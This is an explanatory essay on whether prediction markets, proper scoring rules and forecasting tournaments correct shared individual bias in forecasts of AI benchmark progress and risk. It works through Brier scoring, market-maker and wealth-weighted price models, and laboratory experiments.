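# Whether Prediction Markets Correct Individual Bias in Forecasts of AI Progress and Risk

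## What individual bias is, and what markets, scoring rules and tournaments do

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 when a certain candidate wins an election trades at 30 cents, observers usually read the price as a 30% chance of a win. Economists have long argued that such prices can be more accurate than most individual traders, and forecasting researchers make a similar claim for tournaments in which people state probabilities and earn scores for accuracy. Many of the figures people quote about the pace of AI progress and the harm AI might do now come from these two methods. But people make systematic mistakes when they estimate probabilities, and it is unclear whether markets and tournaments correct those mistakes.

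FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. In spring 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* let people bet play money on the best score any AI system would reach by the end of the year. Prices implied a 57% chance of a score between 60% and 80%, and only a 4% chance of 90% or more. By early September, OpenAI had released a new model, and the company's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 98%.

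Part of the gap may come from the test. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the problems, corrected 12 of them in June and removed another 7, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), and faulty problems can hold scores down. Manifold's rules had provided for an updated version of comparable difficulty. A single surprise also can't show that a price was wrong, since one in 25 of the events that deserve a 4% price will happen. But this miss is suspicious because it resembles so many others. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group paid professional forecasters to predict scores on an earlier mathematics test, MATH. They expected 12.7% by the following June, and the best score was 50.3% (*AI forecasting one year in*). Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts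 and found that nearly every group had expected slower progress. If most of the people who trade on AI share that tendency, the price may reflect it.

### Noise and bias

Suppose the right answer to some question is 60%, meaning that a person who weighed all the available evidence properly would give that forecast. Ten people forecast 45, 50, 55, 55, 60, 60, 65, 65, 70 and 75%. They are off by 7 percentage points on average, but the mean of their forecasts is exactly 60%. Errors like these, which differ at random from person to person, are noise, and averaging the judgments reduces them.

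If every forecast were 20 points lower, the list would run from 25 to 55. The ten people would disagree with one another exactly as much as before, but their mean would be 40. Averaging does not remove the 20-point shift they share. Individual bias here means a systematic error in a person's probability judgments that goes in the same direction for many people.

Person *i*'s forecast is *p* + *b* + *eᵢ*, where *p* is the right answer, *b* the shared bias and *eᵢ* that person's noise. The mean of *n* forecasts is then *p* + *b* plus the mean of the noise terms. If the noise is independent from person to person, averaging divides its typical size by √*n*. Typical noise of 9 points per person shrinks to about 3 points in the mean of ten forecasts and about 1 point in the mean of a hundred. The bias *b* stays the same however many people join.

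That calculation depends heavily on forecasters' errors being independent. If forecasters copy one another or all read the same commentator, one person's random error becomes everyone's and behaves like *b*. The textbook chapter *Forecasting Platforms* notes that many forecasting sites therefore ask people for their own estimate before showing them anyone else's. Biases that pull people in opposite directions distort an average less. Supporters of two rival parties may each overrate their own side, but in an evenly split group much of the error cancels.

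### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome cannot show whether 60% was the right forecast, because the event either happens or it does not. Researchers therefore grade many forecasts together. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Less Noise, More Truth*, in which the forecasting site Metaculus explains its methods, gives the standard example that roughly 70% of the events a calibrated source puts at 70% happen. Likewise, a forecaster who gives ranges meant to contain the true figure nine times in ten should miss about one time in ten. Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, marked one group of forecasters down because one of two results fell far outside their range, though two results are very few to judge by.

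The Brier score grades accuracy more generally. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. The 4% price on a FrontierMath score of 90% or more gets (0.04 − 1)² = 0.92, near the worst possible score of 1. Had every system stayed below 90%, the same price would have got 0.04² = 0.0016. Answering 50% to every question always gets 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) quotes averages from ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions, of about 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters, people whom researchers picked for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments.

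Calibration alone is a weak test. A forecaster who answers 30% to every question, in a set where 30% of the events happen, is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely. Their Brier score is 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%.

A platform can be well calibrated overall and still be biased about AI. Suppose a site gives a 20% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 200 of them happen. Its calibration at that level is perfect. But if 100 of the events concerned AI and 40 of those happened, against 160 of the other 900, its forecasts were far too low on AI and slightly too high on everything else. A platform's overall calibration is therefore only weak evidence about its AI questions. General forecasting skill may not carry over to AI either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*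 describes a tournament in which superforecasters gave lower odds than subject experts did to the benchmark scores that AI went on to reach.

The obvious remedy is to check calibration on AI questions separately, but few forecasts on the largest of these questions have resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), lists this among the field's main weaknesses. The review defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

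### Markets, scored polls and tournaments

The usual prediction market contract, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) call winner-take-all in *Prediction Markets*, pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has a 20% chance and can buy at 4 cents expects to gain 16 cents a share. Their buying pushes the price up. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, demand sets prices, not experts or the "house".

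Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a contract, listed by the betting exchange Tradesports in 2003, that would pay $100 if the Pentagon research official John Poindexter lost his post by the end of August. Early trading implied a chance of about 40%. On 31 July, within minutes of the first reports that Poindexter would resign, the price jumped to around 80. It drifted back toward 50 as August went on without a resignation, and closed at 96 on the day he named a leaving date of 29 August.

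Reading such prices as probabilities assumes that traders do not demand extra payment for bearing risk, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz think is reasonable when the sums are small. If a contract instead pays in proportion to a number, such as a party's share of the vote, its price equals the mean that traders expect. A set of contracts on adjacent ranges, like Manifold's eight ranges for FrontierMath, gives nearly a whole probability distribution. In all of these contracts, how much people choose to bet determines how much their judgment counts. Wolfers and Zitzewitz argue that a price can therefore be accurate even when many traders are not rational, as long as the marginal traders, who trade near the current price and so help to set it, are rational.

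In a scored poll, forecasters state probabilities directly instead of trading, the organisers score them on accuracy, and a formula combines the answers. The formula may be a plain average, or it may give more weight to recent forecasts or to people with good records. Organisers often use a proper scoring rule, a payment rule under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. *Forecasting Platforms* points out that participants need not understand trading or manage a bankroll, and that the organisers avoid gambling law. The difference between markets and scored polls could be large when forecasters share an error. In a market, a few people who are sure that the crowd is wrong can keep buying until the price moves or their money runs out, whereas in a scored poll the formula limits their influence.

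A tournament is a contest on a set list of questions with a ranking at the end, and usually prizes. Tournaments serve more to recruit and motivate forecasters than to combine their forecasts, so organisers can run one with either a market or a scored poll. *FutureEval spring results* describes a tournament that Metaculus held for AI forecasting programs in 2026, with 297 questions and a prize pool of $50,000. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions to provide a human benchmark.

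All these methods depend on resolution, which means using rules written in advance to decide whether an event happened. The rules can be quite exact. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question about an academic test called Humanity's Last Exam, specifies the web page that will decide the answer and the approximate hour someone will read it. Resolution can still fail. Metaculus drew 143 forecasters to a question on the highest scores in several AI benchmarks, then annulled the FrontierMath part.

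Traders are sometimes partly forecasting how a question will be resolved. In Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026*, a market on a set of puzzle games, the price at one point was 16%, and traders were arguing in the comments over what "human" meant. ARC Prize, which makes the test, had set the human baseline at 100% using the second-best human performance on each level, which is well above what an ordinary person would score. Then in September, OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave 62.7% with the standard set-up. The price on that question depends on both what traders believe about AI and which number they expect to count, and an error about the second can easily be mistaken for bias about the first.

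### The platforms

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest prediction markets according to The Information, use real money. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) reports that they handle billions of dollars in trades a month. Manifold uses play money, which may not make it less accurate. Wolfers and Zitzewitz cite a comparison over the 2003 American football season in which real-money and play-money prices were about equally accurate. They also mention the argument that play money ends up with people who have good records, because predicting well is the only way to accumulate it. But football produces results every week and AI questions do not, so the finding may not carry over to them.

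Metaculus says it is not a prediction market. Its users buy no shares and stake no money; they compete for places on accuracy leaderboards and for cash prizes in tournaments. Its headline figure, the Community Prediction, combines all the forecasts on a question, using weights that depend on time. Good Judgment Open is a similar site, run by a company that grew out of an earlier research tournament. Hypermind, which supplied the forecasters for the MATH question, pays them from prize pools under a proper scoring rule, with $5,000 for each question in Steinhardt's contest. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions, so a range that looked overconfident might have been caused by that limit.

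### Which biases might matter for AI

Five candidates come up most often.

- Underestimating compound growth: people treat a quantity that multiplies as if it grew by a fixed amount. Todd admits to having missed that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise in a score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.
- Neglecting base rates: people judge a case by its own details and ignore how often similar things have happened. One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested checking how fast scores had risen on earlier tests, and gave the example of a test called Lambada, on which they went from 7.3% to 49% within a year.
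- Counting correlated evidence twice: people treat signals with a common cause as separate confirmations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that scores on different AI tests tend to move together, so five records from one new model amount to much less than five independent pieces of news.
- Wishful or fearful thinking: people give higher odds to what they hope for or dread. Wolfers and Zitzewitz mention evidence that certain New York gamblers are more likely to bet on the Yankees.
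- Sensitivity to how outcomes are divided into categories: people tend to spread probability over whatever boxes they see, so cutting one box into two can raise the total for both. Manifold's FrontierMath market gave one box out of eight to scores of 90% or more.

These biases do not all push prices in the same direction. In July 2003, with the S&P 500 share index at 985, Tradesports quoted between $5 and $8 for a contract that would pay $100 if the index finished the year under 600. Options prices in Chicago implied a value of about $1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz connect this with the favourite-longshot bias, the tendency of prices to be too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. Sensitivity to categories would also raise prices for remote ranges. Either bias should have made Manifold's 4% too high. In hindsight the price looked too low, so some other error must have outweighed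 them, unless the result was a surprise.

The direction of a forecasting error is not enough to show whether AI forecasters have any particular one of these biases; that has to be tested. Forecasts have also missed in both directions. In an AI Digest survey analysed by Epoch AI, the median forecast of 421 respondents was 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario of rapid AI progress.

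A forecast that is far too low may come from underestimating the growth rate rather than from misunderstanding exponential growth. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey expected the revenue of the leading AI companies to double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. They had compounded correctly from a growth rate that was too small. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did much the same when forecasting the length of software task that AI systems can complete. Cotra extended the doubling trend, added something for a possible speed-up, and within two months thought the forecast much too conservative. In a market, traders who understand exponential growth can profit by correcting prices set by people who do not, but they cannot correct for a change in the growth rate that nobody has noticed.

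## Theory: what honest incentives and market prices can and cannot correct

A trader who sees that a price is wrong can profit by pushing it toward the right value. How far the price moves depends on how much money the trader can risk, what everyone else believes and how often the bets pay out. Economists have worked this out exactly for some simple cases. In a small example, the right probability of an event is 60%. Nine people believe it is 30%, a shared bias of 30 points, and a tenth believes it is 60%. A plain average of the ten forecasts is 33%.

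### Paying for accuracy

Suppose that nobody trades, and an organiser pays each of the ten according to the Brier score, with more money for a lower score. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* loses (1 − *r*)² if the event happens and *r*² if it does not. The loss this person expects is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Both sides multiply out to *p* − 2*pr* + *r*². The term *p*(1 − *p*) does not depend on the report, and (*r* − *p*)² is zero only when *r* equals *p*. So the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

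That calculation uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, though, so a proper scoring rule elicits beliefs without correcting them. One of the nine expects a loss of 0.21 from reporting 30% and 0.30 from reporting 60%, so the payment gives that person no reason to change the report. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that the same algebra works with the right probability in place of the belief, so a report's expected loss exceeds the lowest attainable by the squared distance between the report and the right probability. Over many questions like this one, the rule will penalize the nine for their bias, with an average loss of 0.33 against 0.24 for the tenth.

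Payment can help indirectly. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, mentions that it gives people a reason to find information they would otherwise lack. Someone who expects to lose an average of 0.21 per question but loses 0.33 might also suspect a problem. But the loss on any one question is either 0.09 or 0.49, so it takes ten or twenty resolved questions to distinguish the difference from luck.

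There are infinitely many proper rules. The logarithmic rule, for instance, gives a forecaster ln *r* if the event happens and ln(1 − *r*) if it does not. Proper rules all reward honesty, but they can rank forecasters' accuracy differently. Witkowski and colleagues calculate that if the right probability is 70%, a report of 51% scores better on average than one of 90% under the Brier score, but worse under the spherical rule, which is also proper.

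### Prizes for the top rank

Organisers rarely pay forecasters according to their scores. They usually give prizes to the top-ranked forecasters, which can reward reporting a more extreme probability than one believes. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters compete for one prize on a single question. One believes the probability is 80% and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80% chance.

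People do play this way. Andrew Landgraf won the 2017 contest for predicting college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He told Kaggle afterwards that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the mean of strategically exaggerated reports is more accurate than the mean of honest ones. But when forecasters share a bias, exaggeration can make the mean less accurate. If the nine forecasters who believe 30% lower their reports to 20%, the mean of the ten falls from 33% to 24%.

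The temptation to exaggerate depends on the number of questions. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, studied Probability Football, a free contest in which players gave a probability for each of the more than 250 games in an American professional football season and the top three won cash. For comparison, the researchers created two entries in 2003 that copied the prices on two prediction markets, and these finished seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. In their simulations, the best way to win a prize was to move those prices by one percentage point. About 40% of players reported 0 or 100% for at least a tenth of their games, but they made up only 5% of the top twentieth of the rankings. A contest on a dozen AI questions would leave far more room for an extreme forecast to win by luck.

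Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must sometimes do as well as the honest one. They instead propose a lottery for each question, in which each of the *n* forecasters starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning. The organiser then raises or lowers that chance by 1/*n* times the gap between the forecaster's own score (one minus the Brier loss) and the average score of the others. Forecasters cannot affect the others' scores, so they do best by maximising their own expected score, which requires honest reports. When there are many questions, the organiser awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the most accurate forecaster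 becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

That can take a very long time. In the ten-person example, the unbiased forecaster has a 10.9% chance of winning each lottery and each of the others has 9.9%. The unbiased forecaster would need roughly ten thousand independent questions to finish first nine times in ten. If everybody reported honestly, a plain ranking by Brier score would put the unbiased forecaster first about 98 times in 100 after only fifty questions. Organisers therefore face a tradeoff between getting honest reports and finding the best forecaster quickly.

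### A market maker that always trades

Scoring ten people separately produces ten forecasts. An ordinary market produces one price, but it needs people willing to take both sides of each bet, and a question that interests only a few people may get no trades. Hanson's market scoring rule combines the two methods. It keeps one current forecast, which anyone may replace at any time. Each person who replaces it receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first one's, however many people took part.

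The best-known version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, uses *b* times the logarithmic score. The constant *b* is an amount of money that the sponsor chooses and has nothing to do with bias. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the equivalent version in terms of shares. There is one kind of share for each of the *n* possible outcomes, and a share pays $1 if its outcome occurs. If traders hold *q*₁ shares of outcome 1, *q*₂ of outcome 2 and so on, the total they have paid is given by a cost function:

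C = *b* ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*qₙ*/*b*)), up to a constant.

Anyone who buys shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of one more share of outcome *i* is the rate at which C rises with *qᵢ*:

price of *i* = e^(*qᵢ*/*b*) / (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*) + … + e^(*qₙ*/*b*)).

These prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the market opens with every outcome at 1/*n*, the sponsor loses the most when traders push the price of the correct outcome to 1. That loss is *b* ln 1 − *b* ln(1/*n*), which equals *b* ln *n*. With *b* at $100 and a yes-or-no question, the sponsor can lose at most about $69.

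Suppose such a market stands at 33% and the unbiased trader moves it to 60% by buying 111 shares for about $52. The trader gains about $60 if the event happens and loses the $52 if it does not, for an expected profit of about $15. But anyone who still believes 30% now expects to make about $18 by pushing the price back down to 30%. The market maker pays each trader to move the price toward that trader's own belief, just as a scoring rule does, and the price settles wherever the traders run out of money or willingness to bet. The market maker ensures that traders always have someone to trade with, but it does not correct a bias they share.

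The choice of *b* also affects correction, and Chen and Pennock describe setting it as more art than science. The larger *b* is, the more trading it takes to move the price, so a large *b* protects a good price from foolish trades but makes a bad price more expensive to fix. They also point out that honesty is best only for someone who trades once. A trader who can come back later may bluff, moving the price the wrong way to mislead others and then profiting from their mistakes.

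### What a market price averages

To know where the price settles, one has to say how much each trader will bet. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume logarithmic utility, which means that a trader values a given percentage gain equally whether rich or poor. A trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *p* can buy *x* shares at price *m*. If the event happens the trader has *y* + *x*(1 − *m*), and otherwise *y* − *xm*. The trader chooses *x* to make

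*p* ln(*y* + *x*(1 − *m*)) + (1 − *p*) ln(*y* − *xm*)

as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero and solving gives

*x* = *y*(*p* − *m*) / (*m*(1 − *m*)).

People buy if they think the price is too low and sell if they think it is too high, in proportion to both their wealth and the gap between their belief and the price. Purchases must equal sales, and *m*(1 − *m*) is the same for everyone, so the sum of *y*(*p* − *m*) over all traders must be zero. The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by each trader's share of the money.

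If each of the ten traders has $100, the price is (9 × 30% + 60%)/10, or 33%. The unbiased trader buys 122 shares and puts $40 at risk, while each of the other nine sells about 14 shares and risks $9. The unbiased trader makes by far the largest bet but raises the price only three points above the other nine's estimate of 30%.

If all ten traders had believed 30%, the price would have been 30% and nobody would have traded. A bias that every trader shares passes into the price in full, because any weighted average of forecasts that are all 30 points too low is also 30 points too low. Averaging does reduce noise, but by less when the money is unevenly spread. If one of the ten holds half the money, typical noise of 9 points per person leaves the price off by nearly 5 points, compared with about 3 for a plain average.

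Other attitudes to risk give slightly different prices. When beliefs spread over a range of about 10 points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the price is usually within a point of the mean belief. Very cautious traders push prices toward 0 or 100%, and bold ones push them toward 50%, which is a form of favourite-longshot bias. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while about 62% of people polled thought Bush was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried a range of assumptions about traders and beliefs that would fit both numbers, and the mean belief came out between 54% and 59%. This supports reading the price as an average opinion, but doesn't show whether that opinion was accurate.

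### When traders bet everything they have

Wolfers and Zitzewitz were responding to a less favorable result from the economist Charles Manski. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005) assumes that traders are indifferent to risk and that each has a fixed budget. Such traders bet their whole budget on one side, however slightly they disagree with the price. Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so if Yes costs 70 cents and No costs 30, 70% of the money must be on Yes. The price therefore equals the fraction of the money held by traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies.

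This determines little about the average belief. At a price of 70%, the holders of 70% of the money put the probability above 70%, and the rest put it below. The average is lowest if the believers are barely above 70% and the doubters are at zero, which gives 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. It is highest if the believers are certain and the doubters are just under 70%, which gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 91%. In general, at a price *m*, the average belief lies between *m*² and 2*m* − *m*². The range is narrower when the price is near 0% or 100%. At the 4% that Manifold's traders gave to a FrontierMath score of 90% or more, it would run only from about 0.2% to 8%.

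In the ten-trader example, Manski's model gives a price of 30%. The unbiased trader puts their tenth of the money on Yes, and some of the other traders, who are indifferent at 30%, supply the rest of the Yes money, so the unbiased trader has no effect on the price. If their share of the money grew, the price would stay at 30% until they held 30% of it, then rise in step with their share until both reached 60%, where the price would stop. The example quantifies an earlier argument by Wolfers and Zitzewitz that a price can be accurate if the marginal traders are rational. A minority of unbiased traders can be enough if they are well funded, but otherwise the biased traders remain at the margin.

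Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe Manski's case as a worst case because real traders seldom stake their whole budget on a small disagreement with the market price, and the football data are more consistent with fairly cautious traders. Manski also advises care in applying his result to real markets.

In *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, Mantovani and Filippin tested the theory in the laboratory. They measured people's attitudes to risk, grouped them into more and less cautious markets, gave each person a private clue about which of two states was true, and let them trade. The theory implies that the more cautious markets should have more extreme prices, but they found no significant difference. The trading format mattered much more. When people traded continuously and could see one another's offers, prices ended up near the average belief. When everyone submitted orders at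 once, prices stayed closer to 50%. The researchers had expected the format to matter, but they thought simultaneous orders would bring the price nearer to the average belief, because people who cannot see others' offers have less chance to revise their own opinions. They also asked people for their beliefs again after trading. Beliefs had moved toward the price, so the people with the best clues had often moved away from the truth. An unbiased trader in a biased market may therefore give up a correct opinion after seeing the price.

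### How prices respond to news

Disagreement among traders causes a further error, even if they all interpret news perfectly. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects*, imagine a market on a football match between Italy and Denmark in which traders are more optimistic about Italy the further south they live. When news of an injury favours Italy, Italy shares become more expensive. Southerners can then afford fewer of them, while northerners can afford more of the cheaper Denmark shares. For the market to balance, some northerners have to switch to Italy. The marginal trader is now someone who was less optimistic about Italy to begin with, which cancels part of the news's effect on the price.

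The size of the effect follows from their price equation. Suppose traders are risk-neutral with limited budgets, and their money is spread evenly over starting beliefs from 0 to 100%, so the price opens at 50%. Then news arrives that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it will not. A person who started at 50% should move to 80%, but the price rises only to 67%. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this shortfall grows with the spread of opinion, and that it also appears with risk-averse traders as long as they take on more risk when they are richer. They suggest it as one explanation of the favourite-longshot bias.

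This is a different problem from a shared bias. If the same news reached the ten traders in the example under the same budget rules, the nine would move from 30% to 63%, and so would the price. That is the correct update from 30%, but the right answer would now be 86%. Prices on AI questions could have both problems if most traders start too low and also disagree widely about how much progress to expect.

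### How betting moves the money

Once questions resolve, accurate traders gain money from inaccurate ones, so their beliefs count for more in later prices. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyze this process for traders who follow the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of their wealth that gives the fastest long-run growth. These traders behave exactly like traders with logarithmic utility, so the price is again the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

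If the event happens, a trader's wealth is multiplied by *p*/*m*, the trader's belief divided by the price. If it does not, the factor is (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). In the example, the unbiased trader's $100 becomes $182 if the event happens, and each of the other nine has $91. If it does not happen, the unbiased trader has $60 and the others have $104 or $105 each. Beygelzimer and colleagues observe that this change in wealth follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, with each trader's share of the money in place of the probability that the trader is right.

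Now suppose the ten bet on a long series of independent questions, that the right probability is 60% every time, and that nobody changes their mind. The unbiased trader's wealth relative to any one of the others doubles when an event happens (0.6/0.3) and falls to 57% of what it was when it does not (0.4/0.7). The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 ln 2 + 0.4 ln(4/7) ≈ 0.19 per question.

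The unbiased trader starts with one dollar for every nine held by the other traders. To own nine tenths of the money, the trader needs nine dollars for every one the others hold, so the ratio must grow 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, and dividing by 0.19 gives about 23 questions. If events happen at the average rate, the market changes as follows.

| Questions resolved | Unbiased trader's share of the money | Price |
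|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 33% |
| 5 | 22% | 37% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% |
| 23 | 90% | 57% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 60% |

After 23 questions, there is still a 29% chance that bad luck leaves the unbiased trader with less than half the money, because fewer events happened than expected.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the outcomes come from. Over any series of questions, the market's total loss under the logarithmic rule can exceed that of any given trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the trader's starting share of the money. For the unbiased trader with a tenth, that limit is 2.3. A market stuck at 30% would be expected to reach it within about 12 questions and then exceed it. In a simulation with 100 traders whose beliefs were spread at random between 0 and 100%, the price followed the observed frequency of events very closely over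 150 rounds. The traders never learned anything, so the price adjusted only because money moved between them.

### The conditions for correction

Betting can remove a shared bias if four things hold.

- Some traders are free of the bias. The price cannot go beyond the best belief in the market. If the tenth trader had believed 40% rather than 60%, the money would still have flowed to that trader, more slowly, taking about 40 questions to reach nine tenths, and the price would have approached 40%.
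- They know it, or at least bet as if they did. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider traders who stake only a fraction of what the Kelly rule advises, which is equivalent to mixing their own belief with the market's. The weight of each belief in the price is then wealth times that fraction. If the unbiased trader bets at half strength and the nine at full strength, the opening price is 31.6% rather than 33%. If the unbiased trader bets at full strength and the nine at a fifth, it is about 41%. In general it is sensible to defer to the crowd: the authors mention an online contest in which the plain average beat 99.7% of participants. Correction therefore depends on a confidence-performance correlation, and experiments have found that this varies with the type of problem.
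- They have capital. In Manski's model a small budget achieves nothing. The 23-question calculation also assumes a closed pool of money, and if new biased traders keep arriving with fresh funds, the unbiased trader's share grows more slowly or stops growing. Money can go to the wrong people too. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that a Kelly bettor can grow rich at the expense of more accurate traders who manage their stakes badly.
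- Questions resolve often, and separately. Scores on AI benchmarks tend to move together, so a batch of them that one new model settles counts for little more than a single question. A market on a single question that resolves in 2040 transfers no money for accuracy until then, and meanwhile a trader who wants to correct the price has to leave money tied up in it.

Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, report related conditions from the economist John Ledyard, who found that markets tend to work well when many potential traders hold scattered pieces of information and are good at updating on news. Ledyard adds that prices may not be useful if one or two people have all the information. These conditions concern combining knowledge that is spread among many people. Overcoming a shared bias is harder, because the correct view may belong to only a few people, whose trades must outweigh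 everyone else's.

AI questions meet several of these conditions poorly. Questions about next year's benchmark scores resolve soon enough, but many depend on the same few model releases, and some traders may be new to trading. Questions about catastrophe may never pay out, so researchers have looked for ways to score forecasters against one another instead of against the outcome.

### Recalibration

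An organiser can also correct a bias from outside, by adjusting the combined forecast with a formula fitted to past errors. One common form works on log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. If the average forecast is *r*, the adjusted forecast *r*′ satisfies

ln(*r*′/(1 − *r*′)) = *a* ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)) + *c*.

An *a* above 1 moves the forecast away from 50%. Organisers often want this because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, which leaves the average too close to 50%. Witkowski and colleagues say that such adjusted averages, including the "extremized mean", consistently beat simple averaging in practice.

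For the ten forecasters, however, moving the average away from 50% makes it less accurate. With *a* at 2 and *c* at 0, their average falls from 33% to 20%, further from the right answer of 60%. They need a positive *c*, which raises every forecast. A value of 1.11, which roughly triples the odds, turns 33% into 60%. The organiser can't work out this value from the current forecasts and has to estimate it from questions that have already resolved. If the average forecast was 33% on 24 independent past questions and the events happened 60% of the time, the organiser would know the right figure to within about 10 points either way.

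So recalibration needs about as many resolved questions as the market does. It has the advantage of working even if all ten forecasters are biased, because the correction comes from their record rather than from a trader with better judgment. But it assumes that their bias will be the same on the next question. If the forecasters notice their mistake and correctly start forecasting 60%, the old formula will change that to 82%. AI forecasts have missed in both directions, so an organiser cannot be confident that last year's correction has the right sign.

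## Laboratory markets with biased traders

In a real market nobody knows the right probability, so it takes many resolved questions to distinguish bias from bad luck. Economists can avoid this problem in the laboratory. If an experimenter picks one of two bingo cages at known odds and shows traders a few balls drawn from it, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability, and the experimenter can measure the error in the price whichever cage was picked. When nobody can calculate the odds, as with next week's weather, experimenters can randomly assign volunteers to two markets that describe the same event differently. If the prices differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of them is wrong.

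### Scattered information

Laboratory markets do well when each trader holds part of the answer and interprets it correctly. In an experiment that Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder published in 1988, the true state was X, Y or Z. If it was Y, half the traders learned that it was not X, and the other half that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but the prices came to reveal it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, in *Information Aggregation in Arrow-Debreu Markets*, point out that the design made this fairly easy. Both halves wanted the asset that paid in state Y, so the demand for it was immediately obvious.

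Choo and colleagues set a harder problem for seven markets of 12 people. Each market had three groups of four, and each group was randomly assigned type X or type O. Traders could see the types of the other two groups but not their own. They traded four assets, one for each possible number of X groups, and only the asset for the correct number paid out. If all three groups were X, every trader saw two X's and concluded that the number was two or three. A trader could work out that it was three only by noticing that nobody was trading as if they had seen anything else.

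In early rounds, prices showed little sign of combining the clues. After traders gained experience, prices did indicate the true number, although most traders still could not name it when asked. That supports the argument that a few marginal traders can be enough to make prices accurate. But the theory of wealth-weighted prices requires money to flow to the traders with the most useful clues, and those traders did not earn a larger share of the gains.

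All the clues in these experiments were true, and the market had only to combine them, which is easier than overcoming a shared bias.

### Misjudged odds

Camerer (1987), in *Do Biases in Probability Judgment Matter in Markets?*, studied traders who all saw the same evidence. The experimenter chose cage X with a probability of 60% and cage Y otherwise. X held one red ball and two black, and Y held two red and one black. Traders saw a sample of three balls, drawn with replacement, and then traded an asset whose payoff depended on the cage. The correct probability of X was 75% after a sample of one red and two black, and the correct probability of Y was only 57% after two red and one black. Each of these samples exactly matches the contents of one cage, which leads people who judge by resemblance to overestimate the probability of that cage. Prices came fairly close to the correct values, with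 a modest error toward resemblance that was smaller among experienced traders.

These experiments were meant to test a view described in Camerer's *Do Markets Correct Biases in Probability Judgment?* (1990). Economists generally think that market discipline removes irrationality, or at least that irrational people do not set prices. Camerer later reviewed the laboratory evidence in *The Rationality of Prices and Volume in Experimental Markets* and concluded that markets often reduce individual errors but do not eliminate them. In work on the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what one knows when judging what others will think, trading likewise cut the error by about half, while feedback alone had little effect.

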